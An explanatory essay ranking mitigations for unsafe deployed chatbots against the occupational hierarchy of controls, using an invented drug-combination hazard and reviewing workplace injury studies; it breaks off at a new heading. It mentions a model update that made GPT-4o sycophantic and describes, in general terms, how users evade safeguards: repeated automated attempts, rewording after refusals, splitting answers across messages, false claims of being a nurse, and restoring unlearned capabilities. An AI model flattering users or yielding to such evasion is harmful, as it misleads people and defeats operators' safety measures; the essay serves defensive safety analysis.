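# Ranking mitigations for unsafe behavior in deployed AI models by their reliability

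## The hierarchy of controls and how deployed AI models are corrected

A deployed AI model is one that its developer has released for other people to use, most often as a chatbot or as a service that other companies build into their products. Such models sometimes behave unsafely, for example by helping with a crime, feeding a user's delusion or flattering someone into a bad decision. The developer then has to choose a mitigation, meaning any measure that reduces harm from a model already in use. The developer can cap the length of conversations, block certain answers, rewrite the model's instructions, retrain the model, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it.

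Occupational safety specialists have faced a similar choice for about a century and have settled on a ranking of safety measures called the hierarchy of controls. The ranking starts from a hazard, a source of possible harm such as a solvent or a loud machine in a factory. In AI, the hazard is a capability or tendency of a model that can hurt someone. Whether the ranking applies to AI depends largely on why the specialists put the measures in that order.

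### Five levels and one noisy employer

The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) is the usual version. It lists five levels, from most to least preferred: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. An employer can act on noise at every level. For example, a landscaping company might have machines loud enough to damage hearing.

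Elimination removes the hazard. The company might replant a lawn with ground cover that nobody has to mow, and then there is no mower to hear. Substitution keeps the job but swaps the machine. CDC's *Eliminate or Reduce Noise*, from NIOSH's parent agency, describes a landscaping company that gave one crew battery-powered tools and left another with gas-powered ones. Average exposure was 78 to 82 decibels for the first crew and 92 to 99 for the second. NIOSH recommends a hearing loss prevention program from 85 decibels, so the crew with batteries may not need one. (The line between these two levels is loose. The Canadian government's safety centre, in CCOHS's *Hazard and Risk*, counts buying quiet equipment as elimination.)

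An engineering control is a barrier or device that works without anyone choosing to use it. Lawn tools are hard to enclose, but the company can enclose its workshop compressor, put a dense screen beside it or mount it on vibration isolators. According to CDC's *Implement Engineering Controls*, low-frequency noise travels around a screen, so containing it takes a complete enclosure with tightly closing doors.

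Administrative controls are rules, training and limits on exposure. The company can shorten shifts near the compressor, offer a quiet room for breaks, or move people farther away, since doubling the distance can cut the noise level by as much as 6 decibels. CDC's *Use Administrative Controls* warns that they "require consistent enforcement". The compressor stays just as loud, and the protection lasts only as long as people follow the rules.

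The remaining option is earplugs and earmuffs. In 2014, 53% of noise-exposed American workers did not wear hearing protection consistently, according to NIOSH's *Study Finds Over Half of Noise-Exposed Workers Do Not Use Hearing Protection* (2021). The figure was 52% in construction, where the noise is well known. Even workers who wear earplugs may not be protected, because ear canals differ in size and shape and a plug that seals one may leak in another.

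### Why the order runs this way

Two separate arguments support the ranking, one about the hazard and one about human behavior. CCOHS ranks administrative controls low because they leave the hazard in place. NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they work "without significant human interaction", whereas rules and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. An enclosure around a noisy compressor meets NIOSH's criterion even though the hazard is still there.

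The fullest statement of the case is *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, published in 1985 by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The report adds that a control at the source leaves room for a backup, since workers can still keep respirators for emergencies, while an employer who relies on respirators from the start has no backup left. It also argues that controls at the source are easier to check, because an inspector can measure a ventilation system but can hardly know whether workers wear their masks when nobody is watching.

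The same office acknowledged the limits of these controls. A ventilation system stops protecting anyone when its fan stops. Substitution can fail less visibly, as the history of cleaning solvents shows. Industry once used petroleum naphtha, which burns easily. Peterson recounts in *Principles for Controlling the Occupational Environment* that carbon tetrachloride looked like the ideal replacement until experience showed that its vapor was perhaps the more serious danger. Manufacturers moved on to other chlorinated solvents, but by 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment was reporting suspicions about some of those too. Substitution's high rank is a reason to consider it first, but the replacement still needs its own tests.

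Employers objected mainly to cost. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reconsidered its lead standard, it estimated that engineering controls would cost a group of industries nearly $130 million a year, compared with about $78 million if they could use respirators. OSHA's rules did allow respirators where engineering controls were infeasible or insufficient, in emergencies, and as a stopgap while an employer installed something better. Even if the reasoning behind the ranking is sensible, injury data may not support it.

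### The three-step version, and where the idea came from

Product designers use a shorter list, set out in *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014) by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The guide tells people who draft safety standards to put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. Its reasoning is similar to NIOSH's. Protection built into the product tends to last, while "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated" and users may ignore instructions.

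Guide 51 has no separate step for administrative controls at the design stage, presumably because manufacturers do not manage how their customers work. It does expect designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers unintended uses that follow from readily predictable human behavior. The guide gives children, elderly people and people with disabilities as examples. It does not list saboteurs, but it is predictable that some people will try to break a chatbot's rules. The guide also notes that training and mandatory equipment often control risk in a workplace but may be missing in a home. Many people use chatbots at home, without supervision or training.

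The core idea is older than either list. The Pump Handle (2009), a public-health blog, quotes axioms on lead poisoning by Thomas Legge, a British medical inspector of factories in the early twentieth century. Legge held that protection succeeds when it is external to workers and outside their control, and never fully succeeds otherwise. In 1938 the commentary on an American standard for protective equipment called it "obviously better to remove the hazard" and gave the example of granite cutting, where an exhaust system that draws off the dust is better than a mask. A 1969 standard made clean air the "primary objective" and respirators the fallback. OSHA copied that paragraph word for word in 1971, making the professional practice a legal requirement. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* dates the hierarchy to the National Safety Council in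 1950, but the 1938 commentary suggests the idea is older.

The number of levels in the hierarchy has never been fixed. The National Safety Council's manual had four, and NIOSH still summarized the hierarchy in three in June 1996. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) calls the five-level pyramid "just one version" of a flexible concept. The order of the middle levels has also varied. OSHA's noise rule, for example, accepts administrative or engineering controls without preferring either. Removing the hazard is always at the top, and equipment worn by the worker is always at the bottom.

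### Where a developer can intervene

An AI developer designs its product, as a manufacturer does, but it usually also runs the product on its own servers and can change it while people are using it. It can intervene at seven points, and some interventions are much faster than others.

The deepest level at which a developer can correct a model is its training data. The developer first trains a base model on an enormous body of text, then trains it further on examples of good behavior. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI describing this later stage as fine-tuning on "ideal responses". A change to the original text has no effect until the developer trains a new base model, which normally takes months, but new examples for the later stage can go into the next update.

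Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and retraining changes them. The version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025, about a year after launch. Rolling back to an earlier version is much quicker because its weights already exist. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 25 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and that the company began withdrawing it on April 28. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that on April 29 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow.

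The system prompt is text that the model reads before the user's message. The developer, or a company that builds on the model, writes it and can change it by editing a document. In the same episode, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that a first fix had gone out "last night" and blamed the original system message. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* includes his post. Software can make such edits even faster. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) detects a likely request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the Claude model's prompt in real time.

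The conversation comes next. A chatbot's answer typically depends on the earlier messages as well as the latest one. A developer can set a session limit, which caps the length or number of a user's conversations. This limit is a setting in the surrounding software, and changing it can take hours.

An input filter screens what the user sends, and an output filter checks the model's answer and can block it. How fast a developer can change a filter depends on its type. A developer can quickly extend a database of prohibited content, such as the one Anthropic uses to check uploaded images for known child abuse material. A classifier needs training to recognize a new kind of dangerous answer, though less than the main model does. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes generating the training examples from written rules about what the model may discuss, so a new prohibition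 can start as a new sentence in the rules.

Many chatbots can also use tools to search the web, run code or send email. A developer can switch a tool off, or require a person to approve each use, about as quickly as it can change a session limit. The model may still propose the harmful action but can no longer carry it out with that tool.

The last point of intervention is the user's account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises companies that build on Claude to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. Suspension takes effect at once, but a person or an automated system must first notice the violations.

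Developers often intervene at several points at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to training, system prompts and guardrails in addition to the rollback. Measures closer to the source of the behavior generally take longer, with rollback as the main exception. All of this assumes that the developer controls the servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy without the filters, the session limit or the original system prompt.

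### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

Some people deliberately look for gaps in a chatbot's safeguards, whereas nobody steers a compressor's noise toward the gap in its enclosure. An adversarial user deliberately tries to make the model do what its developer forbids, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to break its safety rules. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic says the most concerning universal jailbreaks are those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

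Effectiveness in ordinary use and reliability should be measured separately. Effectiveness in ordinary use is the share of harm that a mitigation prevents among people who are not trying to defeat it. Reliability is how well the mitigation keeps working across varied conditions, including deliberate attack. An instruction in the system prompt might prevent nearly all accidental harm but fail when a determined user with little expertise tries to get around it.

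A little probability shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose each attempt to get past a filter succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt gets past the filter, is 0.5%. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, after 100 attempts. It passes 50% at the 139th attempt and reaches 99.3% after 1,000. Making the filter ten times better, with p at 0.05%, lowers the chance after 1,000 attempts to 39%. An attacker can cancel that improvement by making ten times as many attempts, which software can send automatically.

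The formula assumes that attempts are independent, each with the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real attackers break that assumption because they learn from failures. They notice which wording drew a refusal and change it, so p rises as they go. If, for illustration, p started at 0.5% and grew by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, the chance of success within 100 attempts would be 99.6% instead of 39%. A universal jailbreak departs from independence more abruptly, since one success can be reused for many other requests, and the person who finds it can post it for everyone else.

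Dependence between attempts can also favor the developer. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending a blocked message 1,000 times is no better than sending it once. The attacker also needs to keep access long enough to make the attempts. If the developer suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, n is limited to 20 for that account, and at a constant p of 0.5% the chance of at least one success is about 10%. The attacker can get more attempts by opening another account.

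## Where each AI mitigation falls on the hierarchy

Occupational safety specialists prefer a measure if it removes the hazard, or if it keeps working when people do not do what they should. Chatbots need an extra test. Users reach a chatbot through text, and the same text can carry an attempt to talk it out of its safeguards. Three questions therefore sort the mitigations:

1. Does the measure remove the hazard, or does it stand between the hazard and the user?
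2. Whose continuing cooperation does it need: the user's, the model's or the operator's?
3. Can text typed by a user undo it?

The operator is the company that runs the chatbot, whether or not it also developed the model. Saying that a model "cooperates" means only that its training leads it to follow an instruction, not that it has any particular motive.

The theoretical case for a ranking is that a measure can fail wherever it depends on something. A barrier covers only the routes its builder thought of, while removing the hazard also closes the routes the builder missed, which are the ones an adversarial user looks for. Each additional party a measure relies on also adds a way to fail. Suppose a warning protects users only if they read it, believe it and act on it, and 80% of those who reach each step complete it. The warning then protects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of users, or about 51%. A measure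 that works without the user avoids these losses, although it can fail in other ways.

This section applies the questions to an invented hazard. A general-purpose chatbot sometimes tells people they can safely take an opioid painkiller with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, when the two together can stop a person's breathing. Most people who get this advice asked in good faith, perhaps because one doctor prescribed the painkiller and another the sedative. A few know the combination is dangerous and want the chatbot's help with it anyway. So the model both makes a factual error and goes along with requests it should refuse.

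Whether a mitigation removes the hazard depends on how widely one defines the hazard. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues for identifying hazards in the whole system, including its users and institutions, not just the AI component. On that view, the hazard is a person taking both drugs, and a button that connects the user to a pharmacist might count as acting near the source. Defining the hazard more narrowly, as a capability or tendency of the model, makes it easier to compare what developers can change, but it also makes changes inside the model look more fundamental than they may be.

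### One ranking and two refusals to rank

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) orders AI mitigations by the level at which they act: first the training data, then the model, then the system around it, and finally the ecosystem, meaning the governments, companies and other groups that have to deal with the product. For the drug hazard, a developer would start with the training data, then retrain the model, then add monitoring and filters, and rely last on documentation and incident reports. This order follows the reasoning in Guide 51, the product-safety guide, that built-in protection is likely to stay effective longer than guards and instructions.

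Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the top of their own list holds for AI. They cite early evidence that developers can produce models that robustly lack knowledge of complex subjects such as science and engineering, but not models that lack simpler tendencies such as toxicity. If that is right, the value of a data-level measure depends on the hazard, and a developer cannot infer it from the measure's rank. This is a serious problem because a ranking is meant to guide choices before test results are available. At the lower levels, techniques that steer a model by adjusting its internal activity remain brittle, and monitoring mostly detects problems, so it reduces harm only if somebody responds in time.

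In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe what a developer can do when a dangerous model has already reached users, though they accept that good engineering designs hazards out beforehand. They sort the options, without ranking them, into five classes: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown.

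Capability and feature restrictions include session resets, output filtering and the removal of dangerous capabilities. A safety engineer would classify session resets as an exposure limit, output filtering as a barrier and capability removal as an attempt at elimination. Grouping them is useful because they all reduce what a user can get out of the model, and O'Brien and colleagues want developers to combine tools to suit the incident. For instance, they suggest output filters against dangerous biological designs, and frequency limits where the danger comes from volume, as with misinformation. But the grouping doesn't rank the tools or show which would withstand an attack.

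Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, declined to rank mitigations for Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. They argued that priorities depend on local costs and on how capable the model is. They recommended keeping the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard that weighs each measure's safety benefit against its cost. They did sort the measures by how soon a developer could use them. Documentation, rate limits and output filters were available immediately, while most changes to the model's training were long-term work. A developer who started with the quickest measures would roughly reverse the order of the hierarchy, which starts at the source of the hazard.

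### Withdrawal, rollback and training data

Withdrawing the chatbot does best on all three questions. A model that is switched off can't give drug advice, and nothing a user types will switch it back on. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish three degrees of withdrawal, which are taking a model off the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, and decommissioning it, which can include destroying the data. After a market removal the weights still exist, so the hazard returns if the company releases the model again. They also list a moratorium, which keeps the model offline until an independent review approves its return.

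Withdrawing the chatbot also takes it away from everyone who used it for something else. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could cause deaths in certain industries, because other products depend on the model. Even in the drug example, withdrawal may not make everyone safer, because some users would call a pharmacist but others would ask a different chatbot.

Removing a feature is less drastic, but it eliminates the hazard only if the hazard comes from that feature. If the operator had built a medication planner into the chatbot, it could remove the planner, but the same model would still answer drug questions in ordinary conversation. The model's weights contain no separate part for pharmacology that an engineer could remove.

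Rolling back to an earlier model is a form of substitution. It works if the latest update introduced the hazard. If the older model gives the same advice about opioids, rollback doesn't remove the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues allow for pulling several previous versions at once when it is unclear whether reverting would help. Like a replacement solvent, the older model needs its own tests. It may also bring back faults that the update had fixed.

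Filtering the training data seems to be the purest form of elimination, since a model cannot repeat what it never learned. For Codex, Khlaaf and colleagues proposed removing code libraries that would make deepfakes and disinformation campaigns cheaper. The drug hazard is harder to filter out because the same facts can cause harm or prevent it. Removing detailed pharmacology might hinder the few users who want help with a dangerous combination, but it would also leave the model less able to warn everybody else and might make the false reassurance more common.

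Ziosi and colleagues call data filtering "deceptively difficult" for reasons that include this dependence on context, the cost of filtering, the errors filters make and the number of languages on the internet. Although filtering happens before the model exists, text supplied later can partly undo it by restoring some of the missing knowledge. A user could paste a pharmacology article into the conversation and ask questions about it, and a chatbot that can search the web may fetch the article itself.

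### Retraining as removal or as habit

Retraining changes the weights, so it seems to act at the source of unsafe behavior, but what it removes is less clear. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. O'Brien and colleagues list RLHF as a way to remove dangerous capabilities, but add in a footnote that it "does not in fact directly remove dangerous capabilities" and only steers the model away from dangerous outputs. They keep it in that category to the extent that it removes a capability *for users*, since dangerous advice that remains in the weights matters little if nobody can get at it.

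*No More, No Less* (2026), a paper on restricting what each user of a model can reach, takes the stricter view that after safety training the weights still encode the computations behind the dangerous answer, and that some prompts can activate them. If a capability almost never surfaces, the difference between the two views matters little for someone who asks once in good faith, but it matters for an adversarial user, who can keep trying prompts until one works.

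Machine unlearning, a more ambitious kind of retraining, is meant to erase particular knowledge from a model's weights. Ziosi and colleagues report that it suppresses harmful capabilities in most situations, but that attackers can easily bring them back with prompts or a little further training. They worry most about whether the suppression lasts, because a developer that mistakes it for removal may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

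In workplace terms, much retraining resembles a safety course. It is meant to make good behavior habitual, and it succeeds if the habit carries over to situations the training did not cover. A chatbot trained to warn people about combining opioids and benzodiazepines may fail to do so when a user gives only brand names or writes in a language with little training data. Ziosi and colleagues say models tend to be less safe in such languages. Retraining can also teach the wrong behavior. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval may drop its warning when a user insists on having taken both drugs for years.

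Retraining can be more reliable than the comparison with a course suggests. The chatbot's factual error may come from bad or missing information, and training on correct information could remove it. Good-faith users would then get a better answer without doing anything. The trained habit is a weaker protection against people who want the dangerous answer, because they actively try to get around it. The same retraining run could therefore act as substitution for good-faith users and as an administrative control for people seeking the dangerous answer.

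### Tool permissions and output filters

Tool permissions are the clearest engineering controls a chatbot operator has, but they do little about bad advice, which is hazardous in itself. They matter more if the chatbot can act, for example by ordering refills from an online pharmacy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that coding assistants separate suggesting code from running it. The same separation would let the chatbot suggest a refill without placing the order.

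If ordinary software outside the model checks the permission, the order will fail even if a user persuades the model to attempt it. The control ranks lower if the operator lets the order through whenever the user clicks "approve". It then depends on the user's cooperation, and people who see the same box twenty times a day tend to click it.

An output filter also resembles a machine guard because it stands between the model and the user and works without the cooperation of either. But unlike a saw guard, which doesn't have to distinguish wood from a hand, a filter has to classify every answer and will get some wrong. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains dangerous drug advice, and the filter catches 95% of the dangerous answers while blocking 1% of the harmless ones. In a million answers, it stops 950 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and lets 50 through. It also blocks 9,990 harmless answers, more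 than ten for every dangerous one it catches. If the operator makes the filter less strict, it will block fewer harmless answers but let more dangerous ones through.

A simple classifier does not take instructions, so text cannot switch it off, but a user can still get around it by asking the chatbot to write its answer as a poem, or to spread it over several messages so that no single message looks dangerous. How often such tricks work has to be tested, and filters differ a great deal. *Beyond guardrails*, a blog post by the software company Red Hat, compares AI filters to web application firewalls, which screen traffic to websites for known attacks. It calls them "at best a safety net" for software that its makers cannot properly secure.

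Many operators rely on filters as more than a backup. IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that development teams often treat them as the primary safety mechanism. Teams do so because a filter requires no retraining, they can update it separately, and one set of filters can serve many products. Guide 51 puts guards second, which assumes that the designer knows how to make the product safe, but AI developers often do not.

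### Limits, instructions and warnings

A session limit is the hardest measure to classify. It is an administrative control in content, like a rule that nobody works beside a compressor for more than two hours. Such rules rank low because supervisors forget them and workers ignore them, but software enforces a session limit automatically. The chatbot stops at its fiftieth message, whatever the user wants or the model would otherwise output. The session limit would therefore rank close to the engineering controls under NIOSH's test of whether a control works without significant human interaction.

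The limit does nothing about the hazard until it takes effect. In the drug example, the chatbot can give dangerous advice in its first reply, so a cap of fifty messages would prevent almost none of the harm. A cap makes more sense when danger builds up during a conversation, as when a user wears down the model's refusals over many messages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that session resets might work much like a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), by cutting the model off from what came earlier.

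Users can get around a session limit by opening a new conversation and, if necessary, pasting in the old one. Session limits also miss harm that builds up across conversations. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a model's effect on a person may come from months of separate chats. Limits on total use apply across conversations. Khlaaf and colleagues suggested treating rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period, as a "primary tool" until developers were confident that they had dealt with the other hazards, even though this would slow down harmless projects.

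A system prompt is an administrative control directed at the model. An operator might write, "Never tell a user that a combination of drugs is safe. Refer the user to a pharmacist." In a workplace, an instruction like this fails because people are tired, are in a hurry, or never read it. The model processes the prompt every time, which removes some of the usual reasons for ranking instructions low.

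However, the prompt can fail because the operator's instruction and the user's message both reach the model as text, and the model may give the wrong one priority. Red Hat compares attacks that exploit this to social engineering, with the model in place of the employee who gets tricked. Our user might claim to be a nurse whose patient already takes both drugs under supervision. A human pharmacist could ask for identification, but the chatbot usually has only the user's word.

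Of all the mitigations, warnings and break reminders depend most on the user's cooperation. A line under each answer advising people to check with a pharmacist could help someone who asked in good faith, but it will not stop someone who wants the combination because it is dangerous. A reminder to take a break after an hour of chatting has no bearing on drug advice, although it may help with other hazards. An attacker can ignore either measure. Khlaaf and colleagues suggested a slightly firmer version for Codex, a delay between requests to encourage programmers to review the generated code. The software enforces the delay, but the programmer still has to choose to review the code.

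Guide 51 would classify all of this as information for end users, its last step. Personal protective equipment, the bottom level of the workplace hierarchy, has no close counterpart among AI mitigations, though the nearest may be a user who looks up every answer elsewhere.

### Vetted access

A developer can also leave the hazard in place and limit who has access to it, as Anthropic does with its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the technical documentation, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says the only difference is that Mythos has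 more permissive safeguards.

The public therefore gets the hazard behind a barrier, while approved organizations get it behind a weaker one. Similarly, a workplace may keep explosives in a locked store that only licensed staff may enter. The lock is an engineering control, and deciding who gets a key is an administrative one. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division in sorting 831 measures from 13 published frameworks by type. It puts content filters under technical measures and access management under operational processes, alongside testing and incident response. It also puts procedures for removing harmful content from training data under operational processes, although the same work comes first in the order from data to ecosystem.

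Users cannot get access to Mythos by sending messages to Fable. An attacker would have to deceive the people who check applications or break into an approved user's account. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that considers keeping its model available to trusted customers during an attack, but shuts everyone out because the attackers might be able to hack into the trusted accounts. Vetted access also relies on approved users to remain honest.

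For the drug hazard, the operator could give hospital pharmacists a version that discusses dangerous combinations in detail and give the public a more cautious one. Pharmacists would face fewer false refusals when they need information to keep patients safe. Both versions would still contain the factual error because they use the same weights, though pharmacists would be better able to notice it.

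Because the weights are identical, comparing the pair also gives an unusually clean measure of how much a barrier reduces performance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced the same arrangement in September. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) noticed that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests computer work done through typed commands. The cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

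Some of Anthropic's safeguards combine two levels of the hierarchy. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5, the June version, handed certain risky requests to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The check that spots a risky request is a barrier, and the handover is a substitution that happens only when the check flags a request. The substitute can have its own weaknesses. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Those attacks are less concerning if the fallback model can't do much damage, which was the reason for choosing it.

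Fable's users and Mythos's users currently run the same weights, and only the software around the model differs. *No More, No Less* proposes moving the restriction into the model by controlling which of its internal computations each user can reach. Vetted access would then act much closer to the source.

### Where the two reasons for ranking disagree

In workplace safety, ranking measures by how close they act to the source of a hazard usually gives the same order as ranking them by how little they depend on cooperation. A battery-powered mower, for example, reduces noise at the source and stays quiet whatever the landscaper does. In a chatbot, the model is both the source of the hazard and the party that has to follow many of the rules, so a measure can act at the source and still depend on the model's cooperation.

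The two rankings conflict most clearly on retraining and output filters. The order from data to ecosystem puts retraining higher because it is closer to the source. Ranking by dependence on cooperation puts the filter first, because retraining works only if the model behaves as trained, whereas a filter can block a bad answer after the training has failed. Session limits and system prompts both belong to the system around the model, but software enforces a session limit far more dependably than a model follows a prompt. For the drug hazard, the prompt is probably still the better choice in ordinary use, because it addresses the dangerous answer and the session limit does not.

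Expert opinion does not settle the ranking. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures against four large-scale risks, including chemical and biological weapons and disruption of critical sectors. Depending on the risk, between 51% and 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective. Filtering was among the eight priority measures, but data curation, safety training and unlearning were not. Sharing incident reports and security information drew the most agreement, at 70% to 91%, although Ziosi and colleagues place incident reporting at their last level. The survey recorded opinions, not test results, and it asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. That assumption favors procedures, because the usual complaint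 about them is poor execution.

The theory most firmly supports placing withdrawal at the top and warnings at the bottom, and these placements hold whichever reason for ranking one prefers. The order of the measures in between depends on who is using the chatbot. For people asking in good faith, a developer can reasonably start with measures close to the source of the error, because correcting the model helps everyone who asks. Against deliberate attacks, whether typed text can undo the measure matters more, and retraining loses much of its advantage over a filter.

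The table applies the three questions to the drug-combination hazard. No measure works unless the operator adopts it, so the cooperation column covers only the cooperation needed after adoption.

| Measure | Effect on the hazard | Cooperation needed afterward | Can typed text undo it? | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Removes it while the model is offline | Operator, to keep it offline | No | Elimination |
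| Removal of a feature | Removes it only if it belongs to that feature | Operator | No, but ordinary chat may give the same advice | Elimination |
| Filtering of training data | Removes some knowledge, including knowledge needed for warnings | None | Partly, if users paste the facts back in | Elimination, in part |
| Rollback | Replaces the model with one that may lack the hazard | Operator | No, but the older model may have its own weaknesses | Substitution |
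| Retraining | May correct the error; often leaves the capability behind a habit | Model | Sometimes | Substitution or administrative control |
| Tool permissions | Block actions such as orders, but not advice | None, or the user if each action needs approval | No, if software outside the model checks them | Engineering control |
| Vetted access | Limits who meets it | Operator and approved users | No, but a false application or stolen account can | Administrative control with an engineered lock |
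| Output filter | Blocks most dangerous answers and some harmless ones | None from user or model; operator must update it | Text can evade it but not switch it off | Engineering control |
| Session limit | Shortens exposure; does little about a bad first answer | None | No, but a new conversation resets it | Administrative control that software enforces |
| System prompt | Leaves it in place and tells the model to avoid it | Model | Often | Administrative control |
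| Warning or break reminder | Leaves it in place | User | No need, since the user can ignore it | Administrative control |

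## Evidence for the ranking from workplaces and hospitals

The arguments for the hierarchy of controls explain why a guard or a safer machine ought to protect people better than a rule, but safety researchers often assume that it does without checking. Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, followed 12 well-regarded Danish construction safety coordinators through 107 working days and used the hierarchy to grade the 280 measures they put in place. The paper calls it a "theoretical assumption" that measures at the higher levels work better. The researchers did not compare the grades with injuries on the sites, so a coordinator got more credit for a safer railing than for an excellent safety meeting, regardless of what happened to the workers afterwards.

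### A hundred studies of workplace safety

The broadest check against actual injuries is a Campbell Collaboration systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), which covers 100 studies of 120 interventions, from safer needles to national laws. Only 16 studies were randomized trials. Another 30 compared a group that received the measure with one that did not, and 54 tracked injuries over time. The reviewers rated the evidence as high quality for about a third of the interventions and low quality for 42%. Their searches ended in July 2015, so the evidence is much older than the 2022 publication date.

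The reviewers concluded in favor of the hierarchy. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when workers did not have to choose to use them. The reviewers call this choice the "decision-to-use".

Hospital needles are the reviewers' best example. Staff can prick themselves on used needles and catch an infection, so manufacturers sell needles that retract or cover themselves. In one study, a hospital trained its staff and then removed the old needles, and injuries fell by 51%. An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safety syringes and needle-free drips but left the old devices within reach, and injuries fell by only 22%. The reviewers suspect that the leftover devices explain the smaller effect, though the two studies may have differed in other ways.

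The review reports many of its results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the measure did not change the odds of an injury, and 0.5 means it halved them. The table compares each of three physical changes with attempts to change what workers do about the same hazard. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the true effects that would fit the data.

| Hazard | Physical change | Odds ratio | Attempt to change behavior | Odds ratio |
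|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in West Virginia | Tree-cutting machines instead of chainsaws | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.52) | Eight hours of training, with site visits and incentives | 1.00 (0.44 to 2.27) |
| Opening boxes in shops | A safer cutter | 0.51 (0.19 to 1.37) | A 15-minute lesson in using the cutter | 0.91 (0.39 to 2.12) |
| Needles on hospital wards | Safety needles | 0.72 (0.29 to 1.83) | A one-hour interactive presentation | 0.45 (0.15 to 1.31) |

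Only the interval for the tree-cutting machines excludes 1. The needle results lean in the opposite direction, and although they come from a randomized trial, it was too small to be conclusive.

The "decision-to-use" finding is also weaker than the reviewers suggest. They pooled the engineering studies separately for devices that work automatically and devices that somebody has to activate. In the controlled studies, automatic devices had an impressive odds ratio of 0.31, but the reviewers give no matching figure for the other kind. They give both figures only for the studies that tracked injuries over time, where the odds ratios were nearly equal, at 0.58 for automatic devices and 0.55 for the rest. The reviewers take these results as a sign that automatic devices work better, but the figures don't show that. The support for the finding therefore comes from individual cases such as the needles.

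It is also unclear which levels of the hierarchy the review compares. Its "engineering controls" include elimination and substitution, so the review cannot show whether replacing a machine works better than putting a guard on it. The category also includes double gloves for surgeons and a new protective uniform for New York firefighters, which NIOSH would presumably call personal protective equipment. Both worked well, with odds ratios of 0.33 for glove perforations and 0.36 for leg burns.

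The reviewers found only two studies of administrative controls, one on preventing robberies in liquor stores and one on infection precautions among nurses, and judged the evidence insufficient. They counted training separately, although NIOSH treats it as administrative. The evidence on training was also limited, and suggested no effect in the first year and a moderate effect over the next two years. The review therefore provides fairly good evidence that engineering controls work, but much less evidence about how poorly rules work.

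One of the largest improvements in the review came from the bottom of the hierarchy. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory, gave offenders two warnings and then dismissed them. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. The study had no comparison group, but a 93% fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The policy largely removed the usual weakness of safety glasses, which is that workers can choose not to wear them.

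The evidence therefore supports part of the hierarchy, because it shows that physical changes generally prevent more injuries than attempts to change individual behavior do. The exact order of the five levels is still an assumption.

### What hospitals choose to do

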